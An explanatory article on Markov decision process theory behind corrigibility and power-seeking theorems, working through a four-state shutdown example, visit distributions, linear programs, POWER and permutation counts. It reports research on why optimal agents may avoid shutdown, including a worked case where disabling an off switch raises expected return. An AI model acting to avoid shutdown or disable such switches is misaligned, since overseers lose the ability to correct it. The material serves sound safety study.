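# Markov decision processes and reinforcement learning theory behind power-seeking and corrigibility theorems

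## Background: sequential decisions, rewards and the shutdown problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a decision maker who acts repeatedly in a changing situation, where each action affects both the immediate gain and later choices. MDPs are the standard framework for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Over the past decade or so, AI safety researchers have used MDPs and related parts of decision theory to study whether a capable artificial agent would let people correct it or switch it off. Much of the disagreement over their theorems is about what the terms mean.

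### States, actions and policies

An MDP has a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment, and a set of actions open to the agent (the decision maker) in each state. At each time step the agent takes an action, and transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, which is what "Markov" means. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treat this as a restriction on the state, which has to include everything about the past that affects the future. If it will matter later whether somebody cut the wire to an off switch, then "wire cut" and "wire intact" have to be different states.

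A four-state example shows how the parts fit together, and readers can try out most of the later theorems on it by hand. The agent begins in *start* and can move to *off* or *a*. The state *off* is terminal, meaning that every action there leads back to *off*, which is a common way to model shutdown. At each step in *a*, the agent can stay or move to *b*, which is also terminal. Every move succeeds with probability 1.

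A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The agent has a choice only at start and at a, with two options at each, so there are four policies. Two of them send the agent straight to off and differ only in what it would do at a, which it never reaches. That leaves three courses of action: go to off, go to a and stay, or go to a and then on to b.

### Rewards and returns

A reward function R assigns a number to each state, and the agent collects the number of whatever state it occupies at each step. Let start pay 0, off pay 2, a pay 1 and b pay 3. The discounted return adds up these rewards over time, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1:

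return = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + γ³R(s₃) + …

Without discounting, the total would grow without limit for an agent that collects reward forever. With γ below 1, the total stays finite because 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

At that discount rate, an agent that goes to off earns nothing at the first step and 2 at every later one. The later steps have a total weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, so its return is 18. An agent that stays in a earns 1 at each of those later steps, for a return of 9. An agent that moves on to b earns 1 for its single step in a, which has weight 0.9, and 3 at every step after that. Those remaining steps have a total weight of 8.1, so its return is 0.9 + 24.3 = 25.2.

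| Course of action | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 0.4 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to off | 18 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Go to a and stay | 9 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Go to a, then b | 25.2 | 1.2 | 3 |

An optimal policy has an expected return at least as high as that of every other policy from every starting state. Every finite MDP has at least one. At γ = 0.9 the optimal policy leads to b. An impatient agent with γ = 0.4 does best by going to off, because the higher reward at b comes a step later and is discounted too heavily to make up for the low reward in a. Both choices give the same return at γ = 0.5. With the same rewards, the discount factor alone can therefore determine whether shutdown is optimal.

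### The Bellman optimality equation

There is a quicker way to find the best policy than adding up every course of action. Write V(s) for the highest expected return that the agent can get from state s. Then

V(s) = R(s) + γ × max over actions of [ sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, action) × V(s′) ]

where P stands for the transition probabilities. In words, the value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the best available action leads, averaged over chance. This is the Bellman optimality equation. (Sutton and Barto write it with the reward arriving on the move from one state to the next, which shifts the bookkeeping by a step.)

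In the example, it can be solved backwards from the terminal states, where V(off) = 2 × 10 = 20 and V(b) = 3 × 10 = 30. Staying in state a forever would be worth 10, while moving to b is worth 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28, so V(a) = 28. At start, the agent compares 20 with 28, picks a, and gets 0 + 0.9 × 28 = 25.2, as before.

Solving the equation exactly requires known transition probabilities, states that have the Markov property, and enough computing power. Sutton and Barto give backgammon, with about 10²⁰ states, as a case where computing power is insufficient, and they describe optimality as an ideal that learning systems can only approximate. The problem is harder when the agent sees only part of the state, because it has to act on its probabilities for the hidden part. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, considers solving this problem exactly to be computationally intractable in general.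 Several of the theorems about shutdown nonetheless concern exactly optimal agents.

### What the discount rate stands for

Discounting can express a preference for earlier rewards or a risk that the process will end. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) explain that maximising the discounted return is the same as maximising the undiscounted total when the process has a 1 − γ chance of ending permanently at each step. One of their examples of such an ending is somebody shutting down a robot. At γ = 0.9, the process would last about ten steps on average.

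The agent's actions cannot change the probability of this kind of shutdown. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a constant γ may be inaccurate where the chance of termination depends on states or actions. An agent that could disable its own off switch is such a case, so models usually represent shutdown as a separate state or event and use γ only to measure patience.

The other common criterion, average reward, does not use discounting. A policy's average reward is the limit, as N grows, of its expected total reward over N steps divided by N. Rewards received only finitely many times do not affect this limit. In the example, the step at start and the single step in a on the way to b therefore have no effect, and the averages are 2, 1 and 3.

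The two criteria converge as γ approaches 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has a policy that is optimal for all discount rates sufficiently close to 1, and *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) states that such a policy also maximises average reward. Here that policy leads to b, and it is optimal for any γ above 0.5. However, a policy can maximise average reward without being optimal under discounting. An agent that stayed in a for a million steps before moving to b would still average 3, although any discounted agent with these rewards would do better to leave sooner.

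Sources also differ over the reward for a terminal state. In the textbooks of Murphy and of Sutton and Barto it is zero, since the state only marks the end of an episode such as a game of chess. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) allows any reward in any state, including terminal states, and the four-state example follows this convention. Adding 10 to every reward then adds 100 to the return of each course of action at γ = 0.9, so their ranking doesn't change. If off and b must instead have zero reward, the agent does best to go straight to off when a gives −1 per step, and to stay in a forever when a gives +1. Adding a constant to the reward for staying active can therefore change whether shutdown is optimal.

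### Lotteries and expected utility

Some of the theorems use an agent's preferences instead of rewards. Their basic object is the lottery, a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and the expected utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Suppose an action at start leads to a with probability 0.8 and to off with probability 0.2. With the rewards above and γ = 0.9, the agent faces a lottery between a future worth 25.2 and one worth 18, and its expected utility is 0.8 × 25.2 + 0.2 × 18 = 23.76. Maximising expected return is a special case of maximising expected utility, in which the outcomes are whole trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and the utility of each is its return. The probabilities may be objective chances or the agent's own degrees of belief, as in the subjective version that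 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent's preferences over lotteries match the expected value of some utility function exactly when they satisfy four axioms. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity). Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two it prefers (independence). A small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed (continuity). *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the result also applies when the outcomes are trajectories. The utility numbers are partly a matter of convention, because multiplying them all by a positive constant, or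 adding a constant to them all, does not change any preference.

A utility function over trajectories can express more than a reward function over states. Reward functions need a fifth axiom, about time, which Bowling and colleagues supplied in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022); according to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward that depends only on the current step can capture a set of preferences if and only if all five hold. The example shows what falls outside. Take an agent that wants to spend exactly three steps in a and then move to b. Its preferences can satisfy all four of the original axioms. Yet with start paying 0, the return from spending k steps in a before leaving is

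γ/(1 − γ) × [ R(a) + γᵏ × (R(b) − R(a)) ]

and this rises steadily with k, falls steadily with k, or stays flat. The best plan is to leave after one step or never to leave, and no assignment of rewards to the four states singles out three. (A larger set of states that included a step counter would solve the problem.) A theorem about reward functions on a given set of states therefore covers fewer agents than a theorem about preferences in general.

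### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

The question that these tools serve received its best-known formulation from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they list four minimum requirements:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
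2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least to tell the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

They worry that ordinary goals work against all this. They argue that, for almost any utility function, an agent can achieve more of what it maximises if it keeps running. In the example above, if leaving the switch alone means a 0.2 chance of ending up in off, the agent's expected return is 23.76. If it can disable the switch without losing any reward, its expected return is 25.2. But if the rewards of off and b are swapped, the same agent chooses to go to off. The "almost any" claim therefore depends on how many goals favour staying on and how many favour shutdown, which the 2015 paper does not count.

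Soares and colleagues also doubted that penalties would help. An agent penalized for deception still has an incentive to look for ways of misleading its programmers that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They wanted an agent that never has an incentive to mislead its programmers.

The shutdown problem is Soares and colleagues' simplified version of the task of building a corrigible agent. An expected-utility maximiser with a shutdown button acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. The programmers have a first attempt at a utility function for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. They must combine the two into one function that makes the agent shut down if someone presses the button, gives it no incentive to prevent the press and none to cause it, makes it build only successors that also obey shutdown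 commands, and otherwise has it pursue the normal goal. Soares and colleagues knew of no function that met all five requirements.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) narrows the task to three requirements: the agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and should otherwise pursue goals competently. Thornley leaves out the corrigibility requirements that the agent repair the button, accept changes to its design and keep its successors obedient. The third requirement matters because an inert machine would satisfy the other two, and Thornley worries that developers forced to choose between shutdownable agents and useful ones might choose the useful ones. This version of the problem is also broader in one respect, since it covers agents that do not maximise expected utility. Thornley keeps the states and actions of an MDP but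 omits the reward function, because the model describes a trained agent with its own beliefs and its own preferences over lotteries.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, removes the ban on an agent causing the shutdown button to be pressed, arguing that an agent about to cause a catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it. Soares and colleagues included the ban because people press the button when an agent misbehaves, so an agent that wants it pressed may misbehave to make that happen. A definition that allows a dangerous agent to seek shutdown therefore needs some other way to prevent agents from becoming dangerous in order to be shut down.

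### Four kinds of result

Thorstad lists some formal papers that researchers use to argue that shutdown is hard to secure, and others that they use to argue the opposite. Turner and colleagues assign the same rewards to states in different ways and count how many of the resulting reward functions would lead an optimal agent to avoid a state like off. A second body of work, whose best-known model is the off-switch game, assumes that the agent is uncertain about what a human wants and calculates when the agent gains by leaving the human free to stop it. Thornley starts with axioms about preferences and derives how any agent that satisfies them will treat its shutdown button. Other results cover agents that are still learning and can consult a trusted mentor before taking a step they could not undo. These results limit how much such an agent can lose and how often it must ask for help.

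## Policies as visit counts, and optimal choice as a linear program

The returns in the four-state example depend on the reward in each state and on how often and how soon the agent visits it. Only the visits depend on the policy. We can calculate a policy's visits once and reuse them for every reward function. The power-seeking theorems rely on this because they concern what optimal agents would do across many reward functions in one environment.

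### Visit distributions

A policy's visit distribution is a list with one number per state. Each number is the expected count of visits to that state, where a visit t steps from now counts as γᵗ of a visit. Turner and colleagues write it as

f = Σₜ γᵗ E[e(sₜ)]

where sₜ is the state at step t, e(s) is a vector with 1 in the place of state s and 0 everywhere else, and E is the average over chance. Many papers call this an occupancy measure.

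Take the states in the order (start, off, a, b), with γ = 0.9. An agent that goes to off spends the first step in start, with weight 1, and all later steps in off, with total weight 9, so its visit distribution is (1, 9, 0, 0). An agent that goes to a and stays there has (1, 0, 9, 0). An agent that moves on from a to b spends one step in a, with weight 0.9, and the rest in b, with total weight 8.1, so it has (1, 0, 0.9, 8.1). Each distribution sums to 1/(1 − γ) = 10, the total weight of all steps, because the agent is in exactly one state at each step.

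Grouping the terms of the expected return by state instead of by time gives

return = Σₛ f(s) × R(s) = f · r

where r is the list of rewards. With r = (0, 2, 1, 3), the three dot products are 18, 9 and 25.2, the same returns as before. If b paid 2 instead of 3, the third would fall to 0.9 + 16.2 = 17.1, and going to off would be best.

When outcomes are random, the visit distribution is the average of the distributions for each outcome, weighted by probability. For the earlier lottery, which ends in off with probability 0.2, it is 0.2 × (1, 9, 0, 0) + 0.8 × (1, 0, 0.9, 8.1) = (1, 1.8, 0.72, 6.48). Its dot product with the original rewards is again 23.76.

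### The linear program

A linear program is the problem of maximising a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces its use for MDPs to work by Manne in 1960 and d'Epenoux in 1963. The variables are visit counts for state-action pairs: d(s, u) is the discounted number of times that the agent takes action u in state s. The program is

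maximise Σ d(s, u) × R(s) over all states and actions

subject to, for every state s′,

Σᵤ d(s′, u) = ν₀(s′) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, u) × d(s, u)

and d(s, u) ≥ 0 for every pair.

Here ν₀(s′) is the probability that the process begins in s′, and the last sum runs over all states s and actions u. The equation is a flow constraint in which visits to s′ equal the visits that begin there plus the discounted arrivals from all states.

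In the example there is one flow constraint for each of the four states:

- start: (go to off) + (go to a) = 1
- off: (visits to off) = 0.9 × (go to off) + 0.9 × (visits to off)
- a: (stay) + (leave) = 0.9 × (go to a) + 0.9 × (stay)
- b: (visits to b) = 0.9 × (leave) + 0.9 × (visits to b)

Two of the counts determine all the others. Let x be the count for going to a, and y the count for leaving a for b. Then x can be anything from 0 to 1, and y anything from 0 to 0.9x. These limits enclose a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0.9), which correspond to the agent's three courses of action. The return is 18 − 9x + 18y, which equals 18, 9 and 25.2 at the respective corners.

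Points between the corners belong to policies that randomise. The probability that such a policy takes an action in a state is the count for that action divided by the total count for the state. Halfway between staying in a and leaving at once, the counts are 4.5 for staying and 0.45 for leaving, so the agent leaves with probability 0.45/4.95 = 1/11 at each step. Its return is 17.1, halfway between 9 and 25.2. This change of variables makes the problem easier because the return is a linear function of the visit counts but a curved function of the leaving probability.

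### Why the corners are deterministic policies

The feasible set contains all visit counts that satisfy the constraints. It has flat faces because the constraints are linear, and it is bounded because the counts always add up to 1/(1 − γ). A bounded set with finitely many flat faces is a polytope, the general version of a triangle or a cube. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives its dimension as |S| × (|A| − 1) when each of |S| states has |A| actions. In the example, only the states start and a offer a real choice, with two options each, so the polytope has two dimensions.

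The corners of the feasible set are the visit counts of the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. A corner is a point that is not an average of two other points in the set. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a short proof in two directions. Suppose first that a deterministic policy's counts were an average of two other feasible sets of counts. If the policy never takes an action in some state, the count for that action there is 0. Counts cannot be negative, so it must also be 0 in both of the other sets. Both sets therefore describe the same actions as the policy in every state it visits, so they must equal the policy's own counts, which contradicts the assumption that they were different.

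Conversely, every corner gives the visit counts of some deterministic policy. Each corner is the unique maximum of some linear function, which we can use as a reward function on state-action pairs. Every finite MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, and because the maximum is unique, that policy's counts must be the ones at this corner.

A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at some corner, so an agent that maximises expected return never needs to randomise. With ten states and four actions in each, the polytope can have up to 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 corners, one for each deterministic policy, but the linear program has only 40 variables and ten flow constraints.

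### What the dual variables mean

Every linear program has a partner, its dual, with one variable for each constraint. Here the dual has one variable V(s) per state. The task is to minimise Σ ν₀(s) × V(s) subject to

V(s) ≥ R(s) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, u) × V(s′) for every state s and action u

This is the Bellman optimality equation with a separate inequality for each action in place of the maximum. Its solution is the optimal value function, which in the example is 25.2 for start, 20 for off, 28 for a and 30 for b. The two programs have the same optimum, 25.2. (The economics survey presents them the other way round and calls the program over visit counts the dual.)

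Economists call V(s) a shadow price, the amount by which the best attainable return would rise if one more visit began in s. An extra 0.1 of a visit beginning in b would add 3 to that return. The inequalities also show how much return a mistake loses. In a, staying for one more step and then acting optimally is worth 1 + 0.9 × 28 = 26.2, which is 1.8 less than leaving at once.

If the process always begins in start, the minimisation does not determine the dual variable for off, because any value from 20 to 28 leaves the optimum at 25.2. The dual variables equal the optimal values in every state if ν₀ gives each state positive weight.

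A designer can also add constraints, such as requiring at least 4.5 discounted visits to off. This constraint cuts the triangle in two and creates a new corner at the visit distribution (1, 4.5, 0.45, 4.05), where the agent in effect tosses a coin in start. The return there is 21.6, so the 4.5 required visits lower the return by 3.6 in total, or 0.8 each. With such constraints, there may be no optimal deterministic policy.

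### Which rewards make a behaviour optimal

The linear program finds the best behaviour for a given reward function. The power-seeking theorems instead use the set of reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal. A visit distribution f is optimal for r when f · r ≥ f′ · r for every alternative f′. Each of these inequalities is linear in r, and the reward functions that satisfy all of them form a cone, a region that contains every positive multiple of each of its points.

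The reward for start doesn't affect which policy is optimal in the example, since every policy visits start exactly once. The other conditions at γ = 0.9 are as follows.

| Course of action | Visit distribution | Optimal when | Probability with uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to off | (1, 9, 0, 0) | R(off) ≥ R(a) and R(off) ≥ 0.1 R(a) + 0.9 R(b) | 0.35 |
| Go to a and stay | (1, 0, 9, 0) | R(a) ≥ R(off) and R(a) ≥ R(b) | 0.33 |
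| Go to a, then b | (1, 0, 0.9, 8.1) | R(b) ≥ R(a) and 0.1 R(a) + 0.9 R(b) ≥ R(off) | 0.32 |

*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* proves that a reward function strictly inside one of these regions has a unique optimal visit distribution. It calls the distance to the region's edge the reward margin. The original rewards have a margin of 0.8, so b stays optimal if changes to the rewards add up to less than 0.8. The regions also limit inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer rewards from what an agent does. Someone who sees an optimal agent go to b learns only that its rewards lie somewhere in the third cone.

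Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution non-dominated if it is uniquely optimal for some reward function at some discount rate. All three in the example qualify. Alternating between two states can produce one that does not. Suppose an agent starts in state c and can stay or switch to state d, where it has the same choice. At γ = 0.9, staying in c gives visits (10, 0), moving to d and staying there gives (1, 9), and alternating gives about (5.26, 4.74). The last point lies on the line between the other two. The agent does better to stay in c if c has the higher reward, and to move to d and stay there if d does. If the rewards are equal, all three policies tie, so alternating is never uniquely optimal.

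Alternation is still a deterministic policy, so it is a corner of the polytope of state-action counts. It stops being a corner when each state's counts are summed over actions, because a reward on states cannot reward the agent for switching itself. Turner and colleagues use rewards on states, so their analysis leaves out some deterministic policies. They prove that this does not change the optimal values, because every reward function has an optimal visit distribution that is non-dominated.

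No assignment of rewards to states can make an agent spend exactly three steps in a before moving to b, for the same geometric reason. That plan has visits (1, 0, 2.439, 6.561), which is 0.19 times the visits for staying in a forever plus 0.81 times the visits for leaving after one step. Whatever the rewards, its return is the same weighted average of their returns, so it cannot beat both.

### From cones to probabilities

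Given a probability distribution over reward functions, the probability that a behaviour is optimal is the probability that a random reward vector falls in its cone. Turner and colleagues call this the behaviour's optimality probability. Suppose the rewards for off, a and b are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Staying in a is optimal when a has the highest of the three rewards, which has probability 1/3.

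Moving on to b is optimal when R(b) exceeds R(a) and R(off) is below 0.1 R(a) + 0.9 R(b). The first condition holds half the time, and when it does, R(a) averages 1/3 and R(b) averages 2/3. Because R(off) is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that it falls below a threshold in that range equals the threshold. Moving on to b is therefore optimal with probability ½ × (0.1 × 1/3 + 0.9 × 2/3), or about 0.32, and going to off is optimal with the remaining probability, 0.35.

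For other discount rates, the probability that off is optimal is (3 − γ)/6. It falls from one half at γ = 0, where the agent cares only about the next step, to one third as γ approaches 1. Ties have probability zero under this or any other continuous distribution, because two different visit distributions give equal returns only on a hyperplane in the space of rewards, which has zero volume.

These optimality probabilities depend on the distribution over reward functions. If the distribution puts all its weight on a single reward function with a unique optimum, every optimality probability is 0 or 1. The cones depend only on the environment and the discount rate.

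### Very patient agents

As γ approaches 1, the total number of discounted visits grows without limit. Multiplying a visit distribution by 1 − γ turns its entries into shares that add up to 1. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds this factor into its definition. For the route to b, the shares are

(1 − γ, 0, γ(1 − γ), γ²)

At γ = 0.99 these are 0.01, 0, 0.0099 and 0.9801, and as γ approaches 1 they become (0, 0, 0, 1). Turner and colleagues call such a limit a recurrent state distribution. It gives the long-run share of time spent in each state. The limits for the other two courses of action are (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). If an agent alternated forever between two states, each would have a share of 1/2.

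The dot product of a recurrent state distribution with the rewards is the average reward, which gives 2, 1 and 3 as before. Rewards along the way don't affect this average because their visit counts stay small while the total visit count grows as γ approaches 1. An agent on its way to b makes one visit to start and at most one to a, however close γ is to 1. Suppose that passing through a gave a reward of −100 instead of 1. At γ = 0.9, the route to b would be worth −65.7, compared with 18 for going to off. But b would still have the higher average reward, and discounted agents would also prefer it once γ exceeded 102/103, or about 0.990.

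*Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems via the Linear Programming Dual* (2019) explains that average reward also has a linear program, whose variables are long-run shares of time. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the corners of its feasible region again correspond to deterministic policies, but only under the unichain assumption, which means that each policy has a single long-run pattern regardless of where the agent begins. The four-state example breaks this assumption because an agent that begins in off stays there, and one that begins in b stays in b. Any model with a permanent shutdown state and another permanent outcome also breaks it. Turner and colleagues avoid the difficulty by listing the recurrent state distributions that an agent can reach from a given starting state.

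### What the power-seeking proofs use

The proofs use sets of visit distributions. From off, the agent has only one, (0, 10, 0, 0). From a, it has two, (0, 0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 9). Swapping the entries for off and a turns the distribution from off into the first of the two from a. The set for a therefore contains a relabelled copy of the set for off, plus one more distribution. Turner and colleagues' theorems start from such comparisons. Both POWER and the counts over orbits use the fact that a state's optimal value is the largest dot product f · r over the distributions f in its set. For average reward, Turner and colleagues compare sets of recurrent state distributions in the same way.

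The proofs use the facts that the set of visit distributions is finite, that for every reward function some member of the set is optimal, and that one such set contains a copy of another. They do not require solving the linear program, so the theorems can cover environments far too large for anyone to compute an optimal policy.

### Tasks that state-based rewards cannot express

All of this assumes a finite number of states and actions, and an agent that always knows which state it is in, though trained systems often don't. It also assumes that goals take the form of rewards on states or actions, which is restrictive. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies which tasks such rewards cannot express. One kind of task it considers is a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses this task if every acceptable policy is optimal from the starting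 state and every other policy is worse.

Their clearest counterexample has two states with two actions in each, and the agent must take a different action in each state. Suppose that in each state both actions always lead to the same next state, so the choice affects only the reward. The return is then the sum of one contribution from each state. The returns of the two acceptable policies, (1, 2) and (2, 1), add up to the same total as those of the unacceptable policies, (1, 1) and (2, 2), because both pairs use the same four contributions. If both acceptable policies are optimal, both unacceptable ones must be too. Letting the acceptable policies have different returns does not help, because with equal totals they cannot both have higher returns than both unacceptable policies.

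A similar problem affects the task of always moving in the same direction across a grid, where the state is the agent's position. Abel and colleagues also point out that rewards cannot distinguish between policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches. For example, the two policies that go straight to off both have visits (1, 9, 0, 0). A designer who cares about what these policies would do in state a has to evaluate them from a as well as from start.

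Visit distributions can also be used to test whether any reward function captures a task, defined as a set of acceptable policies. Abel and colleagues compute the distributions for each acceptable policy and for every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. They then use a linear program to look for rewards that give the acceptable policies equal value and make them better than these neighbours by the widest possible margin. If the margin is positive, the program has found a suitable reward function, and otherwise none exists. In experiments on small environments, usually with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function, and this became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also proved that a task can have a suitable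 reward function in each of several environments without any single reward function working in all of them.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) goes beyond individual counterexamples and gives exact conditions for when a Markovian reward can express three classes of task: those with several objectives, those that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. A requirement that people always remain able to switch the agent off is naturally a modal task.

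Adding memory to the state removes some of these limits. For example, if a grid state records the agent's last move, the reward function can reward moving in a constant direction. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a general method that uses a small machine to track the relevant history alongside the environment. In its mining example, an agent that reaches the marketplace receives a reward of 1 if it has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum. However, the enlarged environment has more states, which changes the visit distributions and the cones. The probability that shutdown is optimal can therefore depend on how finely the modeller divides the world into states.

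## Why most permutations of a reward function favour keeping options open

Unlike Soares and colleagues, Turner and colleagues count how many goals favour staying on. They assign the same rewards to the states in every possible order and compare how many of the resulting reward functions favour each choice. Thorstad (2026) calls this the Orbital Markov Model in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* and notes that most other power-seeking theorems build on it.

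### POWER

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. A first measure is the average optimal value V(s) over many reward functions. Suppose again that the rewards in the four-state example are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, the average optimal value is 5 for state off and 6.5 for state a.

These figures have two flaws. They include the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it collects whatever it does next. They also grow without limit as γ approaches 1, and at γ = 0.99 they are already 50 and 66.5. POWER corrects both flaws:

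POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V(s) − R(s) ]

Here E is the average over reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution with bounded rewards. Subtracting R(s) removes the present reward. The discount weights on later rewards sum to γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns their discounted sum into a weighted average reward per step.

From off, the agent receives R(off) at every later step, so the POWER of off is the average of one draw, 1/2. From a, the agent can stay if a has the higher reward or move to b if b does, so it receives the larger of two draws at every later step. Both draws fall below x with probability x², so the larger one averages 2/3, which is the POWER of a. Neither figure depends on the discount rate.

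Being able to reach a state adds less POWER if the agent can't stay there. If b sent the agent straight back to a, the agent could collect b's reward only every other step. The POWER of a would then be (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

Turner and colleagues also prove that if an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. For a very patient agent, whose γ is close to 1, a single step can therefore change POWER by a large amount only if the agent cannot immediately undo it.

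An action seeks POWER relative to another if the average POWER of the states it leads to is at least as high. When rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, going to a seeks POWER relative to going to off. But this ranking depends on the distribution. If all the weight is on a reward function that is 1 in off and 0 elsewhere, off has a POWER of 1 and a has 0. To get a result that doesn't depend on one choice of distribution, Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its permutations.

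### Permutations, orbits and "most"

A permutation φ relabels the states. Applying φ to a reward function changes which states get which rewards, and applying it to a visit distribution changes which states get which visits. An involution is a permutation that returns every state to its original label when applied twice, such as swapping the states off and a. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all its permuted versions. With four states and four distinct rewards, the orbit has 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 members.

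One set of visit distributions contains a copy of another if some involution maps every member of the second set to a member of the first. As before, swapping the states off and a turns the only visit distribution from off into the one for staying in a, so the set for a contains a copy of the set for off.

Turner and colleagues say that a quantity f₁ is at least as large as f₂ "for most" reward functions if every orbit satisfies

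(number of members with f₁ > f₂) ≥ (number of members with f₁ < f₂)

This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most" because an even split satisfies the inequality, as does an orbit in which every member is a tie. But it is also stricter, since the inequality has to hold in every orbit.

The definition also covers probability distributions over reward functions. A single reward function is the special case in which one function has probability 1. If the rewards for all states are independent and have the same distribution, permuting the states leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so its orbit has one member. The inequality then compares just two numbers, such as 1/2 and 2/3. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) calls a distribution symmetric if permutations leave it unchanged. The paper uses symmetric distributions to study power in finite decision trees,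 where an agent can have any utility function over final outcomes and does not have to maximise discounted rewards.

### The swap argument

The central step of the proof shows that, in such a count, the rewards that favour off never outnumber those that favour a. Let M_off(r) and M_a(r) be the highest returns available from off and a under the rewards r. Let φ swap off and a, and write φr for the swapped rewards. Now take any r that favours off, so that M_off(r) > M_a(r).

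1. After the swap, a is worth at least as much as off was before, so M_a(φr) ≥ M_off(r). Relabelling the visits and the rewards in the same way leaves every return unchanged, and a relabelled version of everything the agent could do from off is available from a.
2. After the swap, off is worth no more than a was before, so M_off(φr) ≤ M_a(r). Because φ undoes itself, an option from off has the same return under φr as its copy has under r. That copy is one of the options from a, so it cannot beat the best of them.

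Together these give

M_a(φr) ≥ M_off(r) > M_a(r) ≥ M_off(φr)

so the swapped rewards favour a. For example, let start pay 0, off pay 3, a pay 1 and b pay 2, with γ = 0.9. Then off is worth 30, while a is worth 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. After the swap, off pays 1 and is worth 10, while a pays 3 and is worth 30. The chain reads 30 ≥ 30 > 19 ≥ 10.

The swap turns different reward functions into different reward functions, because swapping again restores the original. So each reward function that favours off has its own partner that favours a, and among the reward functions that favour one or the other, at most half favour off.

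The pairing doesn't work in the other direction. If off has reward 1, a has reward 2 and b has reward 3, the agent prefers a, and it still prefers a after the swap because it can move on to b. Because of such reward functions, strictly more permutations can favour a than off. The argument for POWER is the same, with averages over a distribution in place of M_off and M_a.

### Counting the 24 permutations

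There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the four states. Under average reward, the reward for start has no effect, and off is best exactly when its reward is higher than both a's and b's. For each of the four possible rewards at start, there are six ways to arrange the other three, and off gets the highest of the three in two of these. Off is therefore best in 4 × 2 = 8 permutations, and going to a is best in the other 16.

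Under average reward, the split is 8 to 16 for any four distinct numbers. With discounting, it can depend on the numbers and on γ. For the rewards 0 to 3, it is still 8 to 16 at γ = 0.9 but 11 to 13 at γ = 0.4. In the three extra cases for off, b has a higher reward than off, but the reward in a is so low that going through a to reach b is not worth it for an agent that discounts this heavily. As γ approaches 0, the split becomes 12 to 12.

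A single swap guarantees only that at least as many permutations favour survival as favour off, so the 2021 theorems alone do not give a two-to-one ratio. Turner and colleagues asked whether many suitable swaps would guarantee a larger majority. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that they do under certain conditions, and also extended the count beyond optimal agents.

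### The theorems and their conditions

The main results apply the swap argument to different sets of options. In the table, "options" are visit distributions and "long-run outcomes" are recurrent state distributions. "Non-dominated" again means uniquely best for some reward function.

| Result | Conditions | Conclusion for most reward functions | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.6 | The options from state s contain a copy of the non-dominated options from s′ | s has at least as much POWER as s′ | Every discount rate |
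| Proposition 6.9, part 1 | In state s, the options after action u contain a copy of those after u′, and the agent cannot return to s after u′ | u leads to at least as much POWER as u′ | Every discount rate |
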